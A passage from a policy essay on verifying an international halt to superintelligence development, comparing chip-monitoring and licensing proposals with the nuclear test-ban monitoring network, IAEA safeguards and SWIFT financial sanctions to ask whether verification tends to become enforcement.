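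By contrast, if the head of the technical body tightens a threshold in an emergency, the draft makes the change lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The whole halt could also have an expiry date, perhaps after five years. But if renewal needed consensus, either country could end the halt by refusing to sign, or threaten to refuse to win concessions on trade or Taiwan. People will want the halt to lapse by default only if they fear the authority in charge more than they fear superintelligence.

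A member can also leave with twelve months' notice. It must first surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and the remaining members may still attack it if it tries to build superintelligence. A small country could hardly resist these terms, but the United States or China could ignore them, and nobody could compel either one without risking a major war. Scher and colleagues mention two possible remedies. Each power could install switches that permanently shut off the other's clusters, or all new chips could need licences from several countries. They leave both out of the withdrawal terms because they prefer to keep deterrents to a minimum. Still, a government worried about the other side leaving would have good reason to ask for them.

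The halt might also collapse. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders could one day have to choose between the risk that a secret project succeeds and the risk of abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves. Even if the halt ended as planned, chip registers and inspectors would probably remain, because the proposed conditions for lifting it include a globally monitored project to develop AI.

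## Nuclear monitoring without power to enforce

Supporters of an AI halt want governments to build the means of monitoring developers before agreeing on limits. Diplomats did much the same for nuclear tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in September 1996 and has still not entered into force. Its signatories created a Preparatory Commission that November, which has since built most of a worldwide network for detecting tests.

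The treaty requires a working verification system from the day it takes effect, so the commission had to start building one before the last ratification. It works in Vienna and already uses the name of the organisation it is preparing, the CTBTO. Its budgets from 1997 to 2025 add up to about $3.1 billion, according to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). If verification systems tend to become enforcement systems, some sign of that should have appeared in three decades.

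### Four kinds of sensor

Seismic stations measure shock waves in the ground. Hydroacoustic stations pick up sound in the oceans, where it travels so well that 11 stations are enough for the whole planet. Infrasound stations detect sound too low for people to hear, such as that from an atmospheric explosion. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and half are also due to detect radioactive gases, which can leak from an underground test. Radioactive traces matter most in a dispute, because a large chemical explosion also shakes the ground but doesn't leave them.

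The table gives the planned numbers and those the commission had certified by the end of 2025, from the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Type of station | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 |
| **Total** | **321** | **293** |

The plan also includes 16 laboratories to analyse air samples, which brings the total to 337 facilities in 89 countries. Their data reach governments in four steps:

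1. The stations send readings to the International Data Centre in Vienna over a dedicated network of satellite and land links. Primary seismic stations transmit all the time, and auxiliary ones transmit when the centre asks.
2. Software groups signals that seem to come from the same event and estimates its time, place and strength.
3. Analysts correct the results, and the centre screens out events that look natural or non-nuclear.
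4. Member states receive the raw data as well as the finished bulletins. In 2025, about 2,000 people in 153 states had access.

Analysts locate an explosion mainly by comparing when its seismic waves reach different stations. If the waves travel at 8 km a second and reach one station ten seconds before another, the second station is 80 km farther from the source. More stations therefore narrow the area to search.

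The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea declared between 2006 and 2017. Twenty-two stations recorded the first, and the CTBTO could place it within an area of 880 square kilometres. The sixth shook the ground about a hundred times as strongly, and 189 stations narrowed the area to 109 square kilometres. The improvement came partly from the bigger explosion and partly from the additional stations. North Korea announced its tests, so these were easier cases than a small test by a state trying to hide it.

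### After a detection

North Korea tested five more times after the network detected its first explosion. The United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions, but the CTBTO could not impose penalties itself.

The treaty enters into force only after 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Although the treaty has 188 signatures, any one of these nine states can prevent its entry into force indefinitely.

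Nobody can request the on-site inspections the treaty provides for until it takes effect. Once it does, a team of up to 40 inspectors could search as much as 1,000 square kilometres for 60 days, with a possible 70-day extension, under the protocol reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. The commission has trained about 240 stand-in inspectors and runs field exercises, but it can't send them to a suspected test site.

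A dispute over China shows the effect of their absence. In February 2026, American officials accused China of conducting a secret test on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its nuclear test site. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded a tremor of magnitude 2.75, and Christopher Yeaw of the State Department saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", according to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. China denied the accusation. The CTBTO (2026) confirmed two very small events 12 seconds apart but could not determine their cause. Its network can identify tests equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb, and these events were far smaller.

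The data centre gives every government the same evidence, but the protocol leaves the final judgement on any event to the member states, so Washington was entitled to reach its own conclusion. President Trump had already threatened in October 2025 to resume American testing "on an equal basis". A year later, in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the group's head warned that this could set off tests by other countries.

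Ratification by the nine governments now blocking the treaty would add little power to stop a test. Inspections would need 30 votes on an Executive Council of 51 states, and inspectors would have to work in the "least intrusive manner possible". If the council suspected a violation, it could ask the state to correct it by a deadline and then take the matter to the full conference of members. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the conference can recommend collective measures but can't impose them. The treaty's drafters deliberately kept verification separate from enforcement, so ratification would improve the evidence without creating a means of enforcement.

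### The Russian stations that went silent

The CTBTO coordinates the network, but the countries that host the stations run them. Russia showed how much that matters in August 2019.

On 8 August, an explosion at a missile test site near the village of Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five employees of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. Outside analysts concluded that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Two days later, some of Russia's seven radionuclide stations stopped transmitting. By 13 August only two were sending data, but two more had resumed by 20 August (Webb 2019, *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*).

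Russian officials first blamed communication problems. Then Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, said handing over the data was "entirely voluntary". A CTBTO spokesperson conceded to ABC News that data sharing was "not binding", partly because the treaty was not in force.

The evidence for a deliberate shutdown is strong but circumstantial. Dawn's *Global network’s nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* (2019) describes a simulation by Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, in which the plume reached the stations at Dubna and Kirov on 10 and 11 August. Both stopped sending data, but so did stations far to the east, which could mean either that officials expected the plume to drift that way or that the network had a fault. DW's *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (2019) quotes Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, on the benefit of the outage itself: "Making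 guilty parties act guilty is an under-appreciated aspect of verification." Lewis also thought the network was too dense for one country to hide an event by withholding data.

Ryabkov also complained, with some justification, that the CTBTO's mandate did not cover weapons development. The accident was not a nuclear test, and foreign governments could have used the readings to work out what kind of weapon had exploded. That would have been the function creep sceptics fear, in which a system for verifying one commitment exposes a state's other military secrets. The host's control over its own stations was a fairly effective defence, but it would also let a host withhold evidence of a real test.

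Hosts can also weaken the network less visibly, by underfunding it. They pay for the upkeep of auxiliary seismic stations, which some poorer countries struggle to afford, and member states can fall behind on their dues. By the end of 2025, the CTBTO had collected about 84% of that year's dues, down from about 95% a year earlier.

### Tsunami warnings and whales

The network's use widened with the commission's encouragement, and Zerbo told Inter Press Service that it had gained "a wider mission than its creators ever foresaw". After the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, the commission began sending data to tsunami warning centres, and in 2025 Cuba and Peru became the 21st and 22nd states to sign agreements for this. Researchers use the recordings to study whale migration, climate change and monsoon rains. At the end of 2025, 28 contracts gave academic and research institutions free access to specific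 data.

None of this gave anyone power over a state that might test a bomb. A tsunami warning centre that uses the same seismic readings as a test-ban analyst can tell people to leave the beach, but it can't make a government do anything. Threatening to withhold the data wouldn't provide much leverage either. Governments could use SWIFT, the messaging network for banks, to enforce financial sanctions because banks need it to do business. A country cut off from the CTBTO's data would lose some useful science and perhaps a few minutes of tsunami warning, but it could continue its weapons programme.

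The new uses may even have made the network harder to abuse, since they give more countries a reason to host stations and keep them working. A wider use becomes threatening only when it gives information to someone who can already coerce others, or when the tool itself can be made to block something.

### How nuclear inspections grew

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. These checks, called safeguards, have become much more intrusive since the agency was founded in 1957, which makes the IAEA a harder case for the view that verification stays within its original limits.

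At first, inspectors visited only particular sites, often because the country that supplied the reactors or material had insisted on it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 required every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its territory, but inspectors still spent most of their time checking what governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, some of it at a site they had regularly visited.

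The agency responded with a new agreement in 1997, the Additional Protocol. States that accept it give inspectors information on their uranium mines, nuclear research and equipment manufacture. They also let inspectors into more places, often at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can wipe surfaces with a cloth and have a laboratory test the cloth for traces of undeclared nuclear work. About 140 states have brought the protocol into force.

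Much of this fits the sceptics' account, since an existing inspectorate made each extension easier and a crisis motivated the largest one. But the extensions only gave inspectors the right to see more, and governments had to consent to each one. Iran signed the Additional Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, and Brazil has not signed it.

The agency's power to punish hardly changed. If its board finds a state in breach, it can call on the state to comply, cut off technical help and suspend its membership rights. For anything stronger, it reports the case to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

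### North Korea and Iran

In 1992, North Korea admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under its first full safeguards agreement. Their samples suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The IAEA asked to inspect two undeclared sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the withdrawal that June, one day before it would have taken effect, and the following year it agreed to freeze its reactor in a deal with the United States.

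That deal collapsed in late 2002. North Korea removed the agency's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again. The board reported the case to the Security Council, which took no action at the time. North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006. The inspectors had found the discrepancy more than a decade before the test, but they depended on governments that could not agree on a response.

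The International Atomic Energy Agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. A 2015 agreement lifted many of them in exchange for limits on Iran's nuclear work and unusually thorough inspections. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began cutting back the inspectors' access in 2021.

On 12 June 2025, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. Inspectors lost track of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. United Nations sanctions returned in September. In November 2025, when the board demanded that Iran account for the uranium,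 inspectors had returned to some undamaged sites but not to the bombed enrichment plants.

Iranian officials accused the agency of giving Israel a pretext. Israel had prepared for such an attack for years and had little need for the board's vote. Still, the agency's findings helped other governments justify force and sanctions, so an inspectorate with almost no power to enforce can contribute to coercion. Iran's reaction also shows how this can undermine verification, because a state that expects inspections to help its enemies has a reason to end them.

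### Where the comparison with AI fails

A seismic station in Kazakhstan can't prevent an explosion in China, whatever software its operators install. But the device proposed in the FlexHEG design sits between an AI chip and the rest of the data centre, so a firmware update could let it block the chip's data traffic as well as monitor it. The test-ban record is therefore reassuring about external monitors for AI chips, such as power sensors, but offers little reassurance about mechanisms inside the hardware.

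IAEA inspectors work inside the buildings they monitor and attach seals and cameras to the equipment, but breaking a seal does not stop a reactor. North Korea could expel the inspectors and restart its reactor within weeks. If a country expelled the people who renewed its chip licences, however, its chips would stop working when the licences ran out. Someone who regards North Korea as the great failure of safeguards will see this as the best argument for licensed chips, while a sceptic will see it as a power over other countries that no nuclear inspector has had.

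Timing also makes a switch more tempting for AI. A large training run lasts weeks or months, so officials who learned of it in the first week would have time to intervene, whereas a nuclear explosion is over before the first station records it.

The test ban was also easier to monitor from a distance, because seismometers thousands of kilometres away can detect a large underground explosion and no government can stop the waves at its border. The heat and electricity use of a training run may reveal a huge data centre to a satellite, but not a thousand chips in an ordinary building. To check smaller clusters, a verifier has to move closer, first to the power supply and network cables and eventually to the chip itself, where adding a lock is easiest.

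## SWIFT and its use for financial sanctions

SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, is nearly indispensable to banks, unlike the test-ban network's data, which countries can do without. A group of banks founded it in 1973 to send each other payment messages quickly and safely. Nearly thirty years later, the US Treasury began searching those messages to trace terrorists' money. Since 2012, SWIFT has also cut off banks in Iran, Russia and Belarus under pressure from governments.

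### Why banks came to depend on it

SWIFT carries payment instructions between banks but does not move the money itself. If a company in Munich wants to pay a supplier in Seoul, its bank sends the supplier's bank a SWIFT message with the names, account numbers and amount. SWIFT delivers the message securely and confirms who sent it. The banks then settle the payment through accounts they hold with each other or with a third bank.

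*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes how SWIFT began. Banks had relied on public telegram and telex services, which were slow and insecure. First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, developed a replacement that it hoped to sell to other banks. European banks and the company's American competitors worried about depending on it, so some of them built SWIFT, a system they would own together. They put the headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. Thousands of banks came to depend on this Belgian cooperative.

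SWIFT carried its first message in 1977, when about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. SWIFT says it now connects more than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries and territories. Around 2,400 of these institutions own SWIFT and elect its 25 directors. The central banks of the G-10 countries oversee it, and Belgium's central bank leads the oversight.

No law required banks to join SWIFT, but each new member made it more useful to the others, since 500 members can form about 125,000 pairs and 11,000 can form about 60 million. A bank that finds a better system gains little by switching unless it can persuade the banks it deals with to switch too.

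A competition case then widened the membership of the network that governments would later use for sanctions. SWIFT had refused to admit the French post office, La Poste, because it was not a traditional bank. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT had a monopoly and had to give fair access.

### From searching records to cutting off banks

| Date | What SWIFT did | Who required it, and how | Whether SWIFT resisted |
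|---|---|---|---|
| From late 2001 | Handed over message records | US Treasury, by subpoena | Complied, but negotiated limits |
| From August 2010 | Handed over records stored in Europe | US Treasury, under an EU-US agreement | No; it welcomed the legal certainty |
| March 2012 | Disconnected about 30 Iranian banks | EU governments, by a Council decision | No; it called the step "unprecedented" |
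| November 2018 | Suspended some Iranian banks | US government, by threatening SWIFT with sanctions | Gave way, calling the step "regrettable" |
| March 2022 | Disconnected seven Russian banks | EU governments, by a Council regulation | No |

SWIFT had refused an earlier request for access to its records, made in 1992 by the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. SWIFT replied that it only carried messages, like a telephone company, and that investigators should ask the banks. It resisted such pressure for most of the 1990s.

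SWIFT gave in after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Treasury's Terrorist Finance Program's Access to Information* (Elsea and Murphy, 2006) explains the legal basis. On 23 September, President Bush used a law on economic emergencies to issue an order against terrorist financing. The Treasury's sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), could subpoena any documents relevant to an investigation under that order. SWIFT kept a copy of its records in Virginia, so OFAC needed neither a new law nor Europe's consent. Bank customers had little protection, because the US Constitution does not cover financial records they have given to somebody else.

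The subpoenas were mass requests that did not name individual suspects. According to the Belgian Privacy Commission's *Summary of the opinion on the transfer of personal data* (2006), the results went into a "black box", from which Treasury analysts could extract messages only through searches related to terrorism. SWIFT (2007) said that its own auditors reviewed every search and that the Treasury could not look for tax evasion or other crimes. *Bank Data Sifted in Secret by U.S. to Block Terror* (Lichtblau and Risen, 2006) reported that SWIFT's executives were considering withdrawing by 2003. They agreed to continue only after senior officials, including Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan, intervened. The two sides also added new controls.

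SWIFT had told its board and the central banks that oversee it about the programme, but not its customers, who numbered about 7,800. American newspapers revealed the programme in June 2006. That September, the Belgian Privacy Commission concluded that SWIFT faced conflicting American and European laws and had made "substantial errors of judgement" in how it complied. Belgian prosecutors declined to take the case further, and the commission cleared SWIFT in 2008.

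In January 2010, SWIFT began storing messages between European banks in Europe, beyond the reach of a subpoena served in Virginia. According to a European Parliament summary, the Treasury lost access to a significant volume of data as a result. The EU and the United States had signed an interim agreement to restore access, but the European Parliament's *EU/USA agreement* (2010) reports that members rejected it on 11 February by 378 votes to 196. The think tank ECFR describes a "frenzy" of American lobbying after the vote, including a visit to the Parliament by Vice President Joe Biden.

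A second agreement took effect on 1 August. Its text, in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion of the Agreement between the European Union* (2010), limits the data to terrorism cases, bans data mining and excludes payments within the single euro payments area. The Treasury must delete unused records within five years. Europol, the EU's police agency, must check that each request is justified and narrow. Once Europol approves a request, SWIFT has to obey it in Europe as well as in the United States. Europol can also receive leads from the programme, so it has some reason to approve requests. Moving the data had restrained the Treasury more than the promises SWIFT negotiated, but only for seven months.

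### The disconnections

The campaign to cut Iran off from SWIFT began outside government. In January 2012 the American pressure group United Against Nuclear Iran accused SWIFT of helping to finance Iran's nuclear programme. A US Senate committee soon approved language that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT itself. On 15 March, EU governments used a single sentence in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2012/152/CFSP* (2012) to ban the supply of "specialised financial messaging services" to listed Iranian institutions. SWIFT (2012) announced that it would disconnect them on 17 March. DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012) put the number of institutions affected at about 30.

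Iran's negotiators made ending the ban a priority in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement. The ban was useful in bargaining because it could be reversed. In January 2016 the EU took many of the banks off its sanctions list, and SWIFT later reconnected them.

In 2018 the United States left the agreement and wanted the Iranian banks cut off again, but the EU did not. Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access to Messaging System* (2018) reports that American officials threatened SWIFT with sanctions if it kept the banks connected, while an EU "blocking statute" was meant to stop it from complying. On 5 November SWIFT suspended some of the banks. It called the step "regrettable" but necessary for the stability of the financial system, according to bne IntelliNews' *SWIFT suspends Iranian banks’ use of interbank transfer network* (2018). SWIFT maintains that it is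 neutral and has no authority to make sanctions decisions, but the threat of American sanctions was enough to bring about a suspension that no European law required.

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Five days later, EU governments adopted *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/345*. Starting on 12 March, it barred SWIFT and other financial messaging services from serving seven Russian banks, including VTB, and any Russian company those banks majority-owned. LeapRate's *EU bans seven Russian banks from SWIFT* notes that the EU spared banks handling energy payments. Some member states had resisted a ban because they relied on Russian energy. EU governments added more banks in June 2022 and again in 2025.

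The central banks of Russia and China had belonged to a forum on SWIFT's oversight since 2012. Membership gave them information but no veto over sanctions. SWIFT's incorporation in Belgium mattered more, because it made SWIFT subject to EU law regardless of what its owners in other countries wanted. A seat on a body that oversees AI monitoring would likewise protect a country little if another government could give the operator orders.

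SWIFT is the sceptics' best historical example of a change of use, because its founders wanted cheaper payments and did not plan to help with sanctions. But searching the records did not gradually turn into cutting off banks. The European Commission confirmed in 2009 that the Treasury had kept to the agreed safeguards, and the disconnections rested on separate laws that did not depend on the subpoenaed records. The subpoenas may have shown governments that SWIFT would obey, but once most of the world's banks relied on SWIFT, governments could have ordered the disconnections without ever having read a message.

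### The theory of weaponised interdependence

Farrell and Newman argue that a few hubs often come to handle most of the traffic in global networks, because new members tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections. Companies build these networks for profit or convenience, and states later discover that they can use the hubs against each other. Many scholars of globalisation had expected trade and communication to spread power more widely. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, for example, argued that networks would have several hubs and become less lopsided over time.

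They can do so in two ways. The panopticon effect is a state's ability to gather information that passes through a hub. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could watch everyone else. The chokepoint effect is a state's ability to cut others off from a hub or penalise them for using it. With SWIFT, the subpoenas were an example of the panopticon effect, and the disconnections were an example of the chokepoint effect.

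The theory sets three conditions:

1. **A concentrated network.** Traffic must pass through a few hubs that are hard to avoid. The oil market has too many sellers to qualify.
2. **Jurisdiction over the hub.** The state needs legal or physical control over it. If hubs lie in several countries, those countries may have to act together.
3. **Suitable institutions at home.** The state needs agencies and laws that can put the hub to use. The United States had OFAC, while the EU could act on SWIFT only when its member governments agreed.

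The internet shows why the third condition matters. Much of its traffic passes through American companies and cables, and the National Security Agency collected huge amounts of it. But the US government had promised to keep online business largely free of government control, had few legal means of ordering companies to cut off foreigners, and believed that an open internet served American interests. It had therefore used the panopticon effect extensively but largely avoided the chokepoint effect up to 2019, when Farrell and Newman published. This is good evidence that surveillance does not automatically lead to coercion, although SWIFT would have seemed to support the same conclusion in 2011, the year before it cut off Iranian banks.

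The 2018 suspensions fit the theory less well. Farrell and Newman thought the United States might struggle to use SWIFT against united European opposition, yet a threat to the company succeeded despite it. A government may not need full authority over a hub if it can make the operator's business too risky.

### How far AI chips fit

The supply of advanced AI chips, which depends on Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, is at least as concentrated as payment messaging. Jurisdiction is divided, but the United States claims authority over many foreign-made chips because companies use American technology to produce them. It also relies on allies such as the Netherlands, which under American pressure has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019. The United States already has an institution for controlling chip exports, BIS, which licenses them much as OFAC administers financial sanctions. All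 three conditions therefore hold for chips that a country has not yet bought.

The panopticon effect is weaker for chipmakers than for SWIFT. SWIFT has a record of every payment instruction it carries, whereas a chipmaker may know only the first buyer. Nvidia's required location software would narrow that gap for some foreign cloud companies, but it would not show what their customers compute.

The comparison fails mainly because a cut-off from new chips takes effect more slowly than a cut-off from SWIFT. A bank needs a new message for each payment, so losing SWIFT hurts it the same day, whereas chips already in a data centre keep working. If a country holds 20% of the world's AI computing power and can buy no more while everyone else doubles theirs every year, its share falls to about 11% after one year and 3% after three. That would seriously hurt a country that wants to compete, but its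 existing chips could still train a dangerous model in the meantime.

Some parts of the industry are more like SWIFT because customers need a continuing service. A cloud company can close a foreign developer's account at once. Chip factories need spare parts and visiting engineers from their suppliers, and when the United States tightened its export rules in October 2022, American suppliers quickly withdrew staff from the Chinese memory maker YMTC. Chips with expiring licences would give the issuer similar power over hardware that customers had already bought. Refusing to renew a licence could be harsher than a SWIFT ban, since it would make the chip useless, while a disconnected bank can still send payment instructions by other means.

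### The incentive to build alternatives

Even if it is never used, the power to disconnect countries from SWIFT can weaken the network it depends on, because countries start looking for alternatives before they are cut off. In 2014, Western politicians discussed disconnecting Russia but did not do it. Russia's central bank began building its own messaging system, SPFS, that year. China launched CIPS, a system for payments in its own currency, in 2015.

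Europe looked for a way around American sanctions too. In January 2019, France, Germany and Britain set up INSTEX for trade with Iran. The economics blog niepelt.ch describes it as a kind of barter exchange. A European buyer of Iranian goods would pay a European company selling to Iran, and a matching payment would take place inside Iran, so no money had to cross the border.

INSTEX, SPFS and CIPS have not displaced SWIFT. INSTEX completed one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023. SPFS has mostly Russian users, and in 2024 the EU barred its banks operating outside Russia from connecting to it. Many banks that use CIPS still send their instructions through SWIFT. Writing the software is easier than getting foreign banks to join, and a payment system is of little use without them. Farrell and Newman think American power would be in greater danger if European allies left, because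 those allies already control important hubs or could credibly build their own.

A rival chip is useful without foreign partners, because a Chinese developer can use a good Chinese-made chip right away, even if nobody else buys it. But making one takes years of engineering and requires equipment that export controls restrict. Chip controls therefore give a country more reason to want its own chips, while making them harder to produce.

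China's response is hard to attribute to the controls alone. China created a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, four years before the American decision to cut off the telecoms company ZTE. Farrell and Newman suggest that this decision made Beijing reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. The controls more clearly affected demand, by giving Chinese companies that preferred Nvidia a reason to buy from Huawei. Those sales help to pay for better chips. Coercion will probably speed up alternatives in China, which has the money and the engineers to build them. Smaller countries cannot build their own, but they could buy Chinese chips.

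The more completely a supplier can disable its chips, the less likely a cut-off has to seem before customers are better off going elsewhere. Suppose American chips are worth 100 a year to a country and its own are worth 60. If a cut-off stops new sales but leaves existing chips running, so that the country keeps half the value, it does better with its own chips once it puts the chance of a cut-off above 80%. If the seller can switch off the chips entirely, the threshold falls to 40%. These figures are invented, but the direction of the effect does not depend on them.

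When a bank moves its payments from SWIFT to another system, the Treasury also can no longer search them. Similarly, a Chinese developer that switches to domestic chips escapes American location checks. Governments that hope to verify an AI agreement through American hardware therefore have a practical reason not to use it for sanctions.
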